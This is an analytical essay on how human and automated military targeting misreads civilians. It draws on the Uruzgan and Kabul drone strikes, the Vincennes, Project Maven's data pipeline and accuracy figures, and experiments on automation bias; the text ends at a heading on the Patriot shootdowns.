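On 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, about seven miles from US special forces and Afghan soldiers who were tracking insurgents. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) describes how a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the special forces on the ground watched the convoy. They misread it even though they followed it for more than four hours before helicopters attacked.

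The death toll is uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports at least 15 dead.

The ground commander believed that insurgents were circling round to reinforce fighters near his troops, and the observers interpreted one detail after another to fit that belief. When the travellers stopped at dawn to pray, the drone crew took it as a sign of the Taliban, although dawn prayer is ordinary in Afghanistan. The convoy then turned away from the troops. *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes an account in which the observers read this as "maneuvering". If driving towards the troops was an attack and driving away was a flanking movement, no change of direction could have shown that the convoy was harmless.

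The drone crew resisted reports of children more than reports of weapons. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of an essay on the strike that quotes the radio transcript, describes how the crew passed on a "possible rifle" at once but reacted with disbelief when the screeners reported "at least one child". Both were uncertain readings of the same video, but the crew wanted stronger evidence for the child than for the rifle. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says that observers had spotted two children but nobody told the helicopter crews.

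Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the Army, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the evidence and give the ground commander reason to doubt the threat. The commander had waited several hours, but he did not clearly know who was in the vehicles. The published summary of McHale's findings attributes the mistake to poor reporting, analysis and training, and mentions no psychological bias.

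The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw bright clothing, which suggested that women were in the convoy. The crews may have accepted this cue more easily because they had not spent the morning building a story about the convoy. But they presumably also had a closer view than the drone did, so the case can't show which of these made the difference.

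This may not have been a failure of expert intuition, since drone crews seldom find out who was really a fighter. But skill doesn't necessarily protect people from bias. In a chapter covering physicians, judges and intelligence officers, Helm, McCormick and Reyna cite research in which experts were sometimes more biased than novices in their own field.

### Kabul and confirmation bias

On 29 August 2021, in one of the last US strikes of the Afghan war, a drone attacked a car in Kabul that American forces believed belonged to an Islamic State bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed several children. The US Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and identified confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and give it more weight than evidence against it.

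Confirmation bias is broader than scenario fulfilment. A person can read every instrument correctly and still show it by asking the wrong questions. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by psychologists Walmsley and Gilbey on pilots deciding whether to fly in doubtful weather. One sign of dangerous weather should outweigh any number of good signs, but the pilots were just as likely to rely on the reassuring evidence.

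Adding observers doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. A drone operator who spoke to Coffee or Die Magazine about the Kabul strike was angry partly because, on every engagement he had been part of, "there are multiple eyes watching what we are doing". Several people also watched the convoy in Uruzgan. If observers start with the same belief about the target, or adopt it from each other, they may make the same mistake.

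### How recognition absorbs an anomaly

Experts use the same knowledge to notice an anomaly and to explain it. Rogers knew enough about F-14s to expect a radar signal and to know why there might not be one, while a novice might not have thought of either.

Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) found in *Problem detection* that discrepancies don't simply add up until people notice a problem. If people judge each discrepancy by their current understanding of the situation, and that understanding is wrong, they can dismiss the discrepancies one at a time.

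An invented example shows how explaining away evidence can leave an analyst overconfident. Suppose the analyst watching the compound starts out 80 per cent sure that it is a weapons store, which is odds of four to one. She then sees three separate things, each twice as likely at an ordinary home as at a weapons store: washing on a line, children in the yard and an unguarded gate. Each should halve the odds, to two to one, then one to one, then one to two, leaving her only 33 per cent sure. If she decides instead that fighters have families, that the children are there as cover and that the guard is asleep, she stays at 80 per cent. Each explanation is plausible, but she needs all three to stay at 80 per cent, and she has treated each as certain.

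Naval officers who build a story to explain a puzzling track run the same risk, because they can make assumptions to fit contradictory data into the story. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people formed only a few explanations from early evidence and struggled to add others later, even when the facts no longer fitted.

Explaining an anomaly away is often correct, though, as it was when Riley on HMS Gloucester disregarded the missing identification signal. An officer who never did this would treat every friendly aircraft that sent no signal as a missile. A rule against explaining anomalies away would therefore remove some of the experts' skill along with their errors. It seems more useful to count the assumptions the favoured explanation requires and ask what observation would show it was wrong.

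Even a deliberate test can fail if the people who run it also interpret the result. The Vincennes aimed its missile-guidance radar at the plane, which might have prompted a military pilot to turn away. An officer then thought the plane had veered towards the frigate USS Montgomery and counted this as another sign of attack.

### What chosen cases can't show

These strikes are famous because they went wrong, just as Riley's judgement is famous because it went right. Selecting only successes or only failures can make intuition look reliable or unreliable, and Kahneman and Klein admit that their two research traditions have tended to do this. Neither set of cases gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

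Larger collections of failures also can't show how often expert judgment fails. The aviation researchers Orasanu and Martin cite a study of 37 accidents that crew behaviour had contributed to. Tactical decision errors played a part in 25 of them, but the study left out flights that landed safely, so it can't show how often crews make bad decisions. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* drew on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. One describes a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child. The archive is good evidence that such misreadings have happened more than once. It can't show how often observers looked at a similar shape and correctly saw a child, because no strike would have followed.

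Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. In another of Walmsley and Gilbey's experiments, pilots rated other pilots' decisions to fly much more harshly when the flight had ended in a crash, although the information available before take-off was the same. Investigators of a mistaken strike know the outcome too, and they know which cue mattered. A crew that explained away the same cue before a sound strike would probably never hear about it.

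In 1988, the US Navy shot down one airliner over the Gulf, where Fogarty put commercial traffic at more than 1,000 flights a week, or over 50,000 a year. That is a tiny error rate per flight, but most of those planes never worried anyone. The traffic figures can't show how often crews mistook an airliner for an attacker when one did worry them.

Simulator studies come closer to measuring a hit rate, because researchers can count errors by crews who weren't chosen for having failed. Hutchins and Kowalski did this with their ten teams. But they deliberately left the scenarios unresolved, as real encounters often are, so they had no right answer against which to score a team's identification. To measure a hit rate, researchers would need to decide beforehand which aircraft in the scenarios were hostile.

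Even chosen cases can disprove the general claim that an experienced person watching the target will notice when something is wrong and stop the strike, because one well-documented exception is enough. The Vincennes is an unusually good exception because of the tapes. It is weaker evidence about causes, since several things went wrong at once and nobody can rerun the day to test whether, for example, a better display would have changed the outcome.

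Near misses show the same judgements without the catastrophe. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired, the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed, and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. People tend to learn less from such events than they could. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes research in which participants judged pilots who had had close calls much like pilots whose flights had been uneventful.

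## Where cues drop out of an automated targeting system

On the Vincennes and in the Uruzgan operation, someone noticed a sign that the target was civilian, and other people explained it away or never heard about it. Software can remove such a sign before anyone notices it.

Suppose the walled compound is a carpenter's workshop. The long crates hold window frames, the truck belongs to a driver who once made a delivery to a weapons store, and the phone that was inside overnight is his. An experienced person standing nearby would notice that someone is using a saw, the men are swinging the crates around carelessly, and nobody is watching the road, all of which would be odd at a weapons store. An automated targeting system could lose each of these signs at a different point.

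### From the world to the screen

The dynamic model of situated cognition, described in *A Process Model of Situated Cognition in Military Command and Control* (Miller and Shattuck, 2004), offers a way to trace where cues are lost. It has six stages. The first three are all the data in the environment, the data that sensors detect, and the data that appears on the decision-maker's own workstation. The other three are what the decision-maker perceives, what she takes it to mean, and what she expects to happen next. Her orders, doctrine, experience and local situation act as "lenses" that influence these last three stages.

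In the workshop example, the sensors come between the first and second ovals. Detection, classification, fusion, ranking and display all come between the second and third. Miller and Shattuck treat that transition as a single step, presumably because software interpreted much less of the data in 2004.

Sensors may miss part of the environment because there are too few of them, they aren't sensitive enough to detect something or specific enough to identify it, the enemy deceives them, or some are broken. What the sensors detect limits what anyone can learn from the system afterwards. People may hide more data when they customise their screens to cope with the volume, and they can't easily tell what their settings have hidden.

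Losing data isn't always harmful. Nobody needs to know how many tiles are on the workshop roof, for example. Miller and Shattuck point out that an incomplete picture can still be accurate if the right data gets through.

Automated systems can add false information as well as omit cues. A program that labels a window frame as a weapon, for example, puts a weapon on the screen that was never in the yard. The diagram leaves out this kind of error because it shows the second and third ovals as subsets of the first. Miller and Kujawski (2008), in *Integration of the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition*, allow for it when they warn that inaccurate sensor data can reach decision-makers as misinformation.

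To find where a cue was lost, researchers also have to know what was really there. *Using the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to Assess Network Centric Warfare* (Shattuck, Miller and Miller, 2007) applied the model to a field exercise in which drones were the main sensors. The researchers could compare GPS records for the enemy vehicles with recordings from the operations centre. Targeting staff in a real war have no such record of what was really there.

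### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, probably the best-documented American automated targeting system, began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it first but left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Maven's budget is classified, and Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the project has been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests for years. Much of the public account therefore comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews. Kraus praises the book's neutrality but thinks readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes got a curated view.

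The name Maven covers both the algorithms that recognise objects in images and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays the results. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* bases its description partly on unpublished Palantir documents and officials' statements. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS the number has grown a lot since. The platform puts material such as drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one map. Computer-vision programs find possible targets in live video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

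Large language models, added later, answer questions in ordinary language and search thousands of detections for patterns over time. The Pentagon's AI chief said the platform had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Manson says in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the system's developers counted six points in a decision cycle where a person was involved. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

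### The workshop in six steps

The system in this example is invented, but its steps loosely follow the published descriptions of Maven.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light, heat and radio signals from the workshop | Video and a phone's location |
| Detection | Frames of video | Boxes around possible objects |
| Classification | The image inside each box | A label and a probability |
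| Fusion | Labels, the phone's location and older reports | One record for the site |
| Ranking | Records for many sites | A list in order of priority |
| Display | The list | A box on a map and a short summary |

**Sensor.** A drone films the yard from several kilometres away. If each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground, a man's shoulders are about five pixels wide and his expression isn't visible. No microphone is close enough to pick up the saw. The system mainly loses bodily and sensory signals here, along with anything that happens while the drone is elsewhere. The video does show the careless handling of the crates and the unwatched road.

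**Detection.** A program searches each frame for objects and draws a box around anything it finds. It boxes the truck, the men and the crates but can't box the missing guard, so this is the stage where the absence of an expected event is most likely to be lost. Another program could in principle infer from the lack of boxes that nobody was guarding the road, but only if the record includes where the camera was pointing. Otherwise, an unguarded road looks the same in the record as a road that nobody filmed.

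Programs that examine each frame separately also handle time badly. When the Maven team first tried its algorithms in Somalia, the boxes around objects flickered because the software would find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Manson told Hendrix that the software was also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it. Engineers can reduce the clutter by raising the score an object needs to get a box, but the software may then also miss a child standing half behind a wall.

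**Classification.** The next program assigns a label to whatever is in each box. A common kind of classifier gives every label on a fixed list a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If label k has the score z_k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose the list for long objects contains only "weapons crate", "ladder" and "stretcher", and a crated window frame scores 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The correct answer isn't on the list, so the classifier shares all the probability among wrong ones.

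The 67 per cent depends only on the differences between the three scores, so it would be the same if all three were five points lower. An object that resembles nothing on the list can therefore get the same percentage as one that closely resembles a weapons crate. If such an object gets 67 per cent, the approver sees the label "weapons crate" when the program shows labels above 60 per cent, and no label when the threshold is 70. Either way, she doesn't learn that the object was unfamiliar.

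Engineers can add a label for "other", or score each label separately so that all the scores can be low. Both help, but the "other" label works only as well as the examples used to train it, and an object with uniformly low scores may go unlabelled.

Classification also tends to remove local and social meaning. "Person carrying crate" is a correct label for both a man with a weapon and a carpenter. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test in North Carolina in which a program picked out a tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed that it was right. The tank was decommissioned, and the Army was using it as a practice target. The label "tank" was also correct, but it describes what the object looks like and not whether it still works.

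The labels come from people. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and Manson told The Wire China that they were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

**Fusion.** Software then combines its data about the site into one record. Military sensors often use custom data formats, which have to be translated into a common one. Suppose the phone's location is accurate only to within 150 metres, so the phone could be anywhere in a circle that contains the workshop and thirty houses. If the common format has a field for "phone at site" but none for the size of the circle, the record will show only "yes". Someone reading it can't see how imprecise the location was, so they won't know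 to doubt it for that reason.

The combined record can also make one piece of evidence look like three. Suppose one in ten of the compounds that reach this step is a weapons store, so the odds are one to nine. The truck is six times as likely to appear at a weapons store as at other compounds, the phone four times and the crates three times. If the program treats the three as independent, it multiplies the odds by 72 and gets eight to one, or a probability of 89 per cent. But the same driver brought all three. If his phone and crates add no evidence beyond his truck, the odds rise only to six to nine, or 40 per cent.

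Fusion can also add information. For example, combining the video with a register of local businesses might well clear the workshop of suspicion.

**Ranking.** A formula turns each record into a score. Suppose it gives 4 points for the truck, 3 for the phone and 2 for the crates, so the workshop scores 9. Suppose the record also contains an informant's report that the workshop belongs to a carpenter. The formula has no term for that report, so the site still scores 9, and the score doesn't show that the sources disagree. CSIS describes how Maven compares weapons for a strike, but not how it orders targets, so its account doesn't show whether a contrary report would move a site down the list.

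**Display.** The approver sees a yellow box on a map, a score and a still picture. Analysts collected two days of video showing customers arriving empty-handed and leaving with doors, but the summary contains a single moment, so changes over time are easily lost. Maven does highlight some changes, such as a build-up of equipment that may reveal a new base, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. But the software has to recognise the equipment to do this, and it may not recognise customers leaving with doors.

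Small design choices can also hide a cue. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, and that a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Messages to people outside the system may contain even less information. According to Kraus, in 2022 US staff sent Ukraine "points of interest" that often gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. If a recipient got nothing else, they could not have known whether anyone had doubts.

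### What later steps can't recover

Information theory sets an exact limit on how far later steps can make up for these losses. Let Y be the truth about the compound, X the scene, and T the record that reaches the approver. The mutual information between Y and X is

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the compound before anyone looks at the scene, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. If the system makes T from X and from nothing else that bears on Y, then

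I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

Under the data-processing inequality, a record can't contain more information about the truth than the scene it came from, and no person or machine working only from the record can recover information lost in recording.

In a hypothetical set of 100 compounds, 50 are weapons stores and 50 are workshops, and all have long crates in the yard. Forty of the weapons stores post a guard on the road, as do ten of the workshops, whose owners worry about thieves. Someone who knows which compounds have guards can classify 80 of the 100 correctly, and this cue provides about 0.28 bits of information per compound. If the record mentions only the crates, an approver working from it alone has no information to separate the two types and can expect to get 50 right, regardless of experience or computing power.

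The limit also applies to large language models. A model that searches thousands of Maven detections may find patterns that no analyst had time to look for. But a model given only the detections can't infer that the road was unguarded unless something in them reflects it.

Experience helps the approver interpret what is in the record, but to learn what it omits, such as how this particular yard sounded, she has to look elsewhere. She can open the original video, if somebody kept it, or telephone someone who knows the street. CSIS reports that Maven users can move easily between sources on one screen, so they may still be able to find a cue that is missing from the summary.

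A shorter record isn't always worse. If software removes only details that have no bearing on Y, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality also describes only what someone could learn in principle. The approver could learn more from a crude summary than from video that nobody has time to watch, even if the video contains plenty of information about the workshop.

### Three kinds of loss

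The workshop's cues disappeared for three different reasons, and people who want them back have to know which reason applies.

The sensor never captured the sound of the saw, so better software can't recover it. A microphone or a person on the street could pick up such a sound.

The data format had no field for the size of the phone's circle. The video showed the men handling the crates carelessly, but there was no label for that. Engineers could add the missing field or label once someone realised it mattered. Tacit cues are harder to add because the analyst may not be able to tell the engineers what to include.

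The software had the informant's report and gave it no weight. That may have been a mistake, or the informant may have been wrong so often that ignoring the report was sensible. To find out, somebody would have to compare the informant's earlier reports with what troops later found.

Staff could find where a cue dropped out by showing an experienced analyst the material from different steps. If she doubts the target when on the street but not when watching the full video, the sensor probably missed the cue. If she doubts it from the video but not from the fused record, the format probably had no place for the cue. If the cue is in the record, engineers can change that entry and see whether the score changes.

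A cue that sensors capture can still be lost if the data is then deleted, because a program can't learn to give weight to a pattern when no examples remain. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that when the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 aircraft were wiped after every mission.

### How accurately Maven recognises objects

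The early accuracy figures seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its first combat trials, in the Middle East in December 2017. Kraus writes that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

Both may be right, since the places were different and "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, and a program draws boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. Few of the published figures for Maven come with an explanation of which of these they measure.

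| Time and place | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, Middle East | About 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine |
| First use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, before the 2021 withdrawal | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30% detection scores | The Wire China |
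| Tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the drop in unfamiliar terrain shows how such programs fail. The algorithms had learned from images of deserts. In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was green. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and couldn't recognise tanks whose turrets had been blown off. They may have learned only what intact tanks look like on sand, whereas a person who knows what a tank is can usually recognise a damaged one.

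Maven's detection scores recovered after retraining. The team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes engineers retraining the algorithms overnight. However, she told The Wire China that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections for somebody to reject.

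Bloomberg's report that Maven scored 60 per cent and human analysts 84 appears to be the latest published comparison between the two. The analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven's main early user. This is a single comparison, and Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline. CSIS reports that the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since a separate assessment of the corps's 2023–2024 exercises, but this describes the whole platform, not its recognition score. The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably out of date, though it isn't clear by how much.

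In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and the resulting algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for officials to demonstrate them to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking, and the effort to put target recognition on drones had not succeeded.

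These scores measure object recognition, not how well Maven or anyone else can tell a weapons store from a workshop. Even if a program scored 99 per cent on trucks, the analyst's doubt about the compound would be just as important.

### What software notices and people miss

A fair comparison must also include the cues that people miss. *Point, click, destroy* describes an incident in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

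An automated system can detect a person or vehicle without establishing who is there. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and helicopters attacked it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports the survivor's account that the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home.

Software doesn't get tired, and there is far more video and imagery than people can watch. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Much of the time, then, nobody would review the material without the program, let alone an experienced analyst who might sense that something is wrong. Even a program that discards most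 cues preserves some that would otherwise be missed.

Even when people were working on a target, they often had little time to think about it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Maven, estimated that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS also quotes the assessment of the corps's exercises, which found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If Cukor's estimate applied to the older cell, its 2,000 members did about as much analysis as 60 people doing nothing else, so the hundredfold cut in staff may overstate the loss of people with time to notice an anomaly. The cut is still large, and some of those who moved data by hand may have noticed things as they did so.

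Sensors can also provide cues that people can't perceive directly. Radar and infrared let Maven's users see through cloud and other obstructions. For example, a heat image might show that the workshop's stove is lit every night, which would suggest that somebody lives there.

Software can also combine many weak cues in the same way every time, which people find hard, as the studies of clinicians showed. *Raven Sentry* describes software for Afghanistan that analysed large volumes of information to predict where attacks would happen. Suppose 2 per cent of sites are weapons stores, and a program has ten independent cues, each one and a half times as likely at a weapons store as elsewhere. Few analysts would pay attention to any one of them, but if a site shows all ten, they multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 2 per cent to 54. The calculation depends on the cues being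 independent, and the driver with his truck, phone and crates shows how easily a program can wrongly assume that they are.

*MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that algorithms can outdo people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy, and that they help "if definable signatures exist". A tank has such a signature, though snow can hide it. The only signature of a weapons store that a camera can record may be the behaviour of the people around it, and much of what the analyst noticed was behaviour.

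## What the person approving a machine-proposed target can still notice

The person who approves a strike, usually cited as the safeguard against these losses, might catch a software mistake, but only if some sign of it reaches her and she has time to think about it. She also has to be willing to doubt the software and experienced enough to know what a sound target looks like.

### What reaches the approver

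The approver has only the yellow box, the score and the still picture of the carpenter's workshop. She has never watched the yard, so she can't share the analyst's feeling that it looks wrong. Her own doubts would have to come from an odd detail in the picture or from what she already knows about the district or the software.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single "best" target. This differs from ordinary over-trust, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Training commanders to be sceptical may reduce over-trust, but a sceptical commander who sees only one target still doesn't know what the software removed. She could open the original video, but a tidy summary gives her little reason to.

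### Petrov's false alarm

The most famous example of a person overruling a warning system suggests that people can add something the display doesn't show. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* repeats the writer Paul Scharre's verdict that a human in the loop saved humanity.

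Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and starting a nuclear war with five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, but this was weak evidence at first because the radars couldn't detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes into its flight.

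Anyone could state these reasons, and a programmer could easily turn the first into a rule. Petrov also told the Washington Post in 1999 that he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut", and he put his confidence at only about fifty-fifty. But he had never seen a real nuclear attack, so he had no remembered pattern to compare the alarm with. On Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody could have acquired a skilled intuition about such attacks. He did know the warning system well, and a sense that it was misbehaving might have been real skill. We can't tell from the interviews, since his reasons may have become tidier over the years.

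Petrov's most useful knowledge, about how the Americans would probably start a war, wasn't on the screen. An approver might similarly know that half the yards in a district belong to carpenters. However, Petrov had one extraordinary alarm to consider, while most approvers have a list of targets. His success also doesn't show how reliable such judgements are, because an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right that night too.

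### Time to doubt and time to check

Automation can make the list of proposed targets much longer. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One officer could spend more than two working days on each target in the first case, but less than ten minutes in the second, assuming an eight-hour shift. Press reports from Gaza describe approvals that took as little as 20 seconds.

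Time pressure probably affects an approver's ability to check a doubt more than her ability to notice a cue. If the right cue is visible, an experienced approver might feel uneasy almost at once, as Riley did on HMS Gloucester. But she can't check that doubt in 20 seconds. When few targets are wrong, most such doubts are false alarms, so she may well learn to ignore them.

### Starting from the machine's answer

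Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. In the classic 1999 experiment *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that told them, usually correctly, when something needed attention. The gauges were always accurate.

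Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent. When the gauges contradicted the aid's instruction, students followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time. Psychologists call missing an unreported event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. An approver would make an omission error if she overlooked a school because the software hadn't marked it, and a commission error if she approved the workshop despite seeing window frames in the picture.

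The percentages don't transfer to targeting staff because the participants were students using a 1990s program. But the correct answer was visible to them throughout, so adding the missing cues to a display won't necessarily make people use them.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most participants then received advice they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their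 competence.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice.

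| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which participants switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of making this error when the AI was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice that the researchers counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. A score of 52 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

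The last row's figure of almost half probably overstates how often cadets refused good advice. It apparently includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds hadn't rejected anything. The paper counts 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which should be about 519 (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds).

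Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and test results should matter in real life. An approver who has heard that her system passed its tests in the desert could likewise trust it too much in snow.

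*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to real targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real system's interface and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. This is algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

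That is good evidence against the idea that military people will automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. But Shereshevsky describes how willing people were to approve strikes, not how well they told sound targets from wrong ones. People who are wary of software can still reject sound proposals. An explanation that makes them more willing to approve a strike is useful only if the target is sound. Participants may also have trusted the human officers too much, in which case slightly more skepticism toward the software wouldn't be enough.

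In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more senior than cadets, what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey therefore doesn't provide an error rate.

In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating the output of recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, perhaps because the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

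The trainees apparently ignored the software and trusted their own eyes, but they often misjudged what they saw. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the clearer version of one set of films, trainees shot the person about 93 per cent of the time when he or she carried a rifle and about 71 per cent of the time when it was a camera.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the team's longer report, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. An approver looking at a box and a score has much less reason to feel confident.

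These newer experiments may also underestimate automation bias because participants had no time to get used to a system that was nearly always right. At West Point, the advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An approver who has accepted 500 sound targets in a row may therefore be more prone to these errors than a cadet on the tenth plane.

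### The Patriot shootdowns

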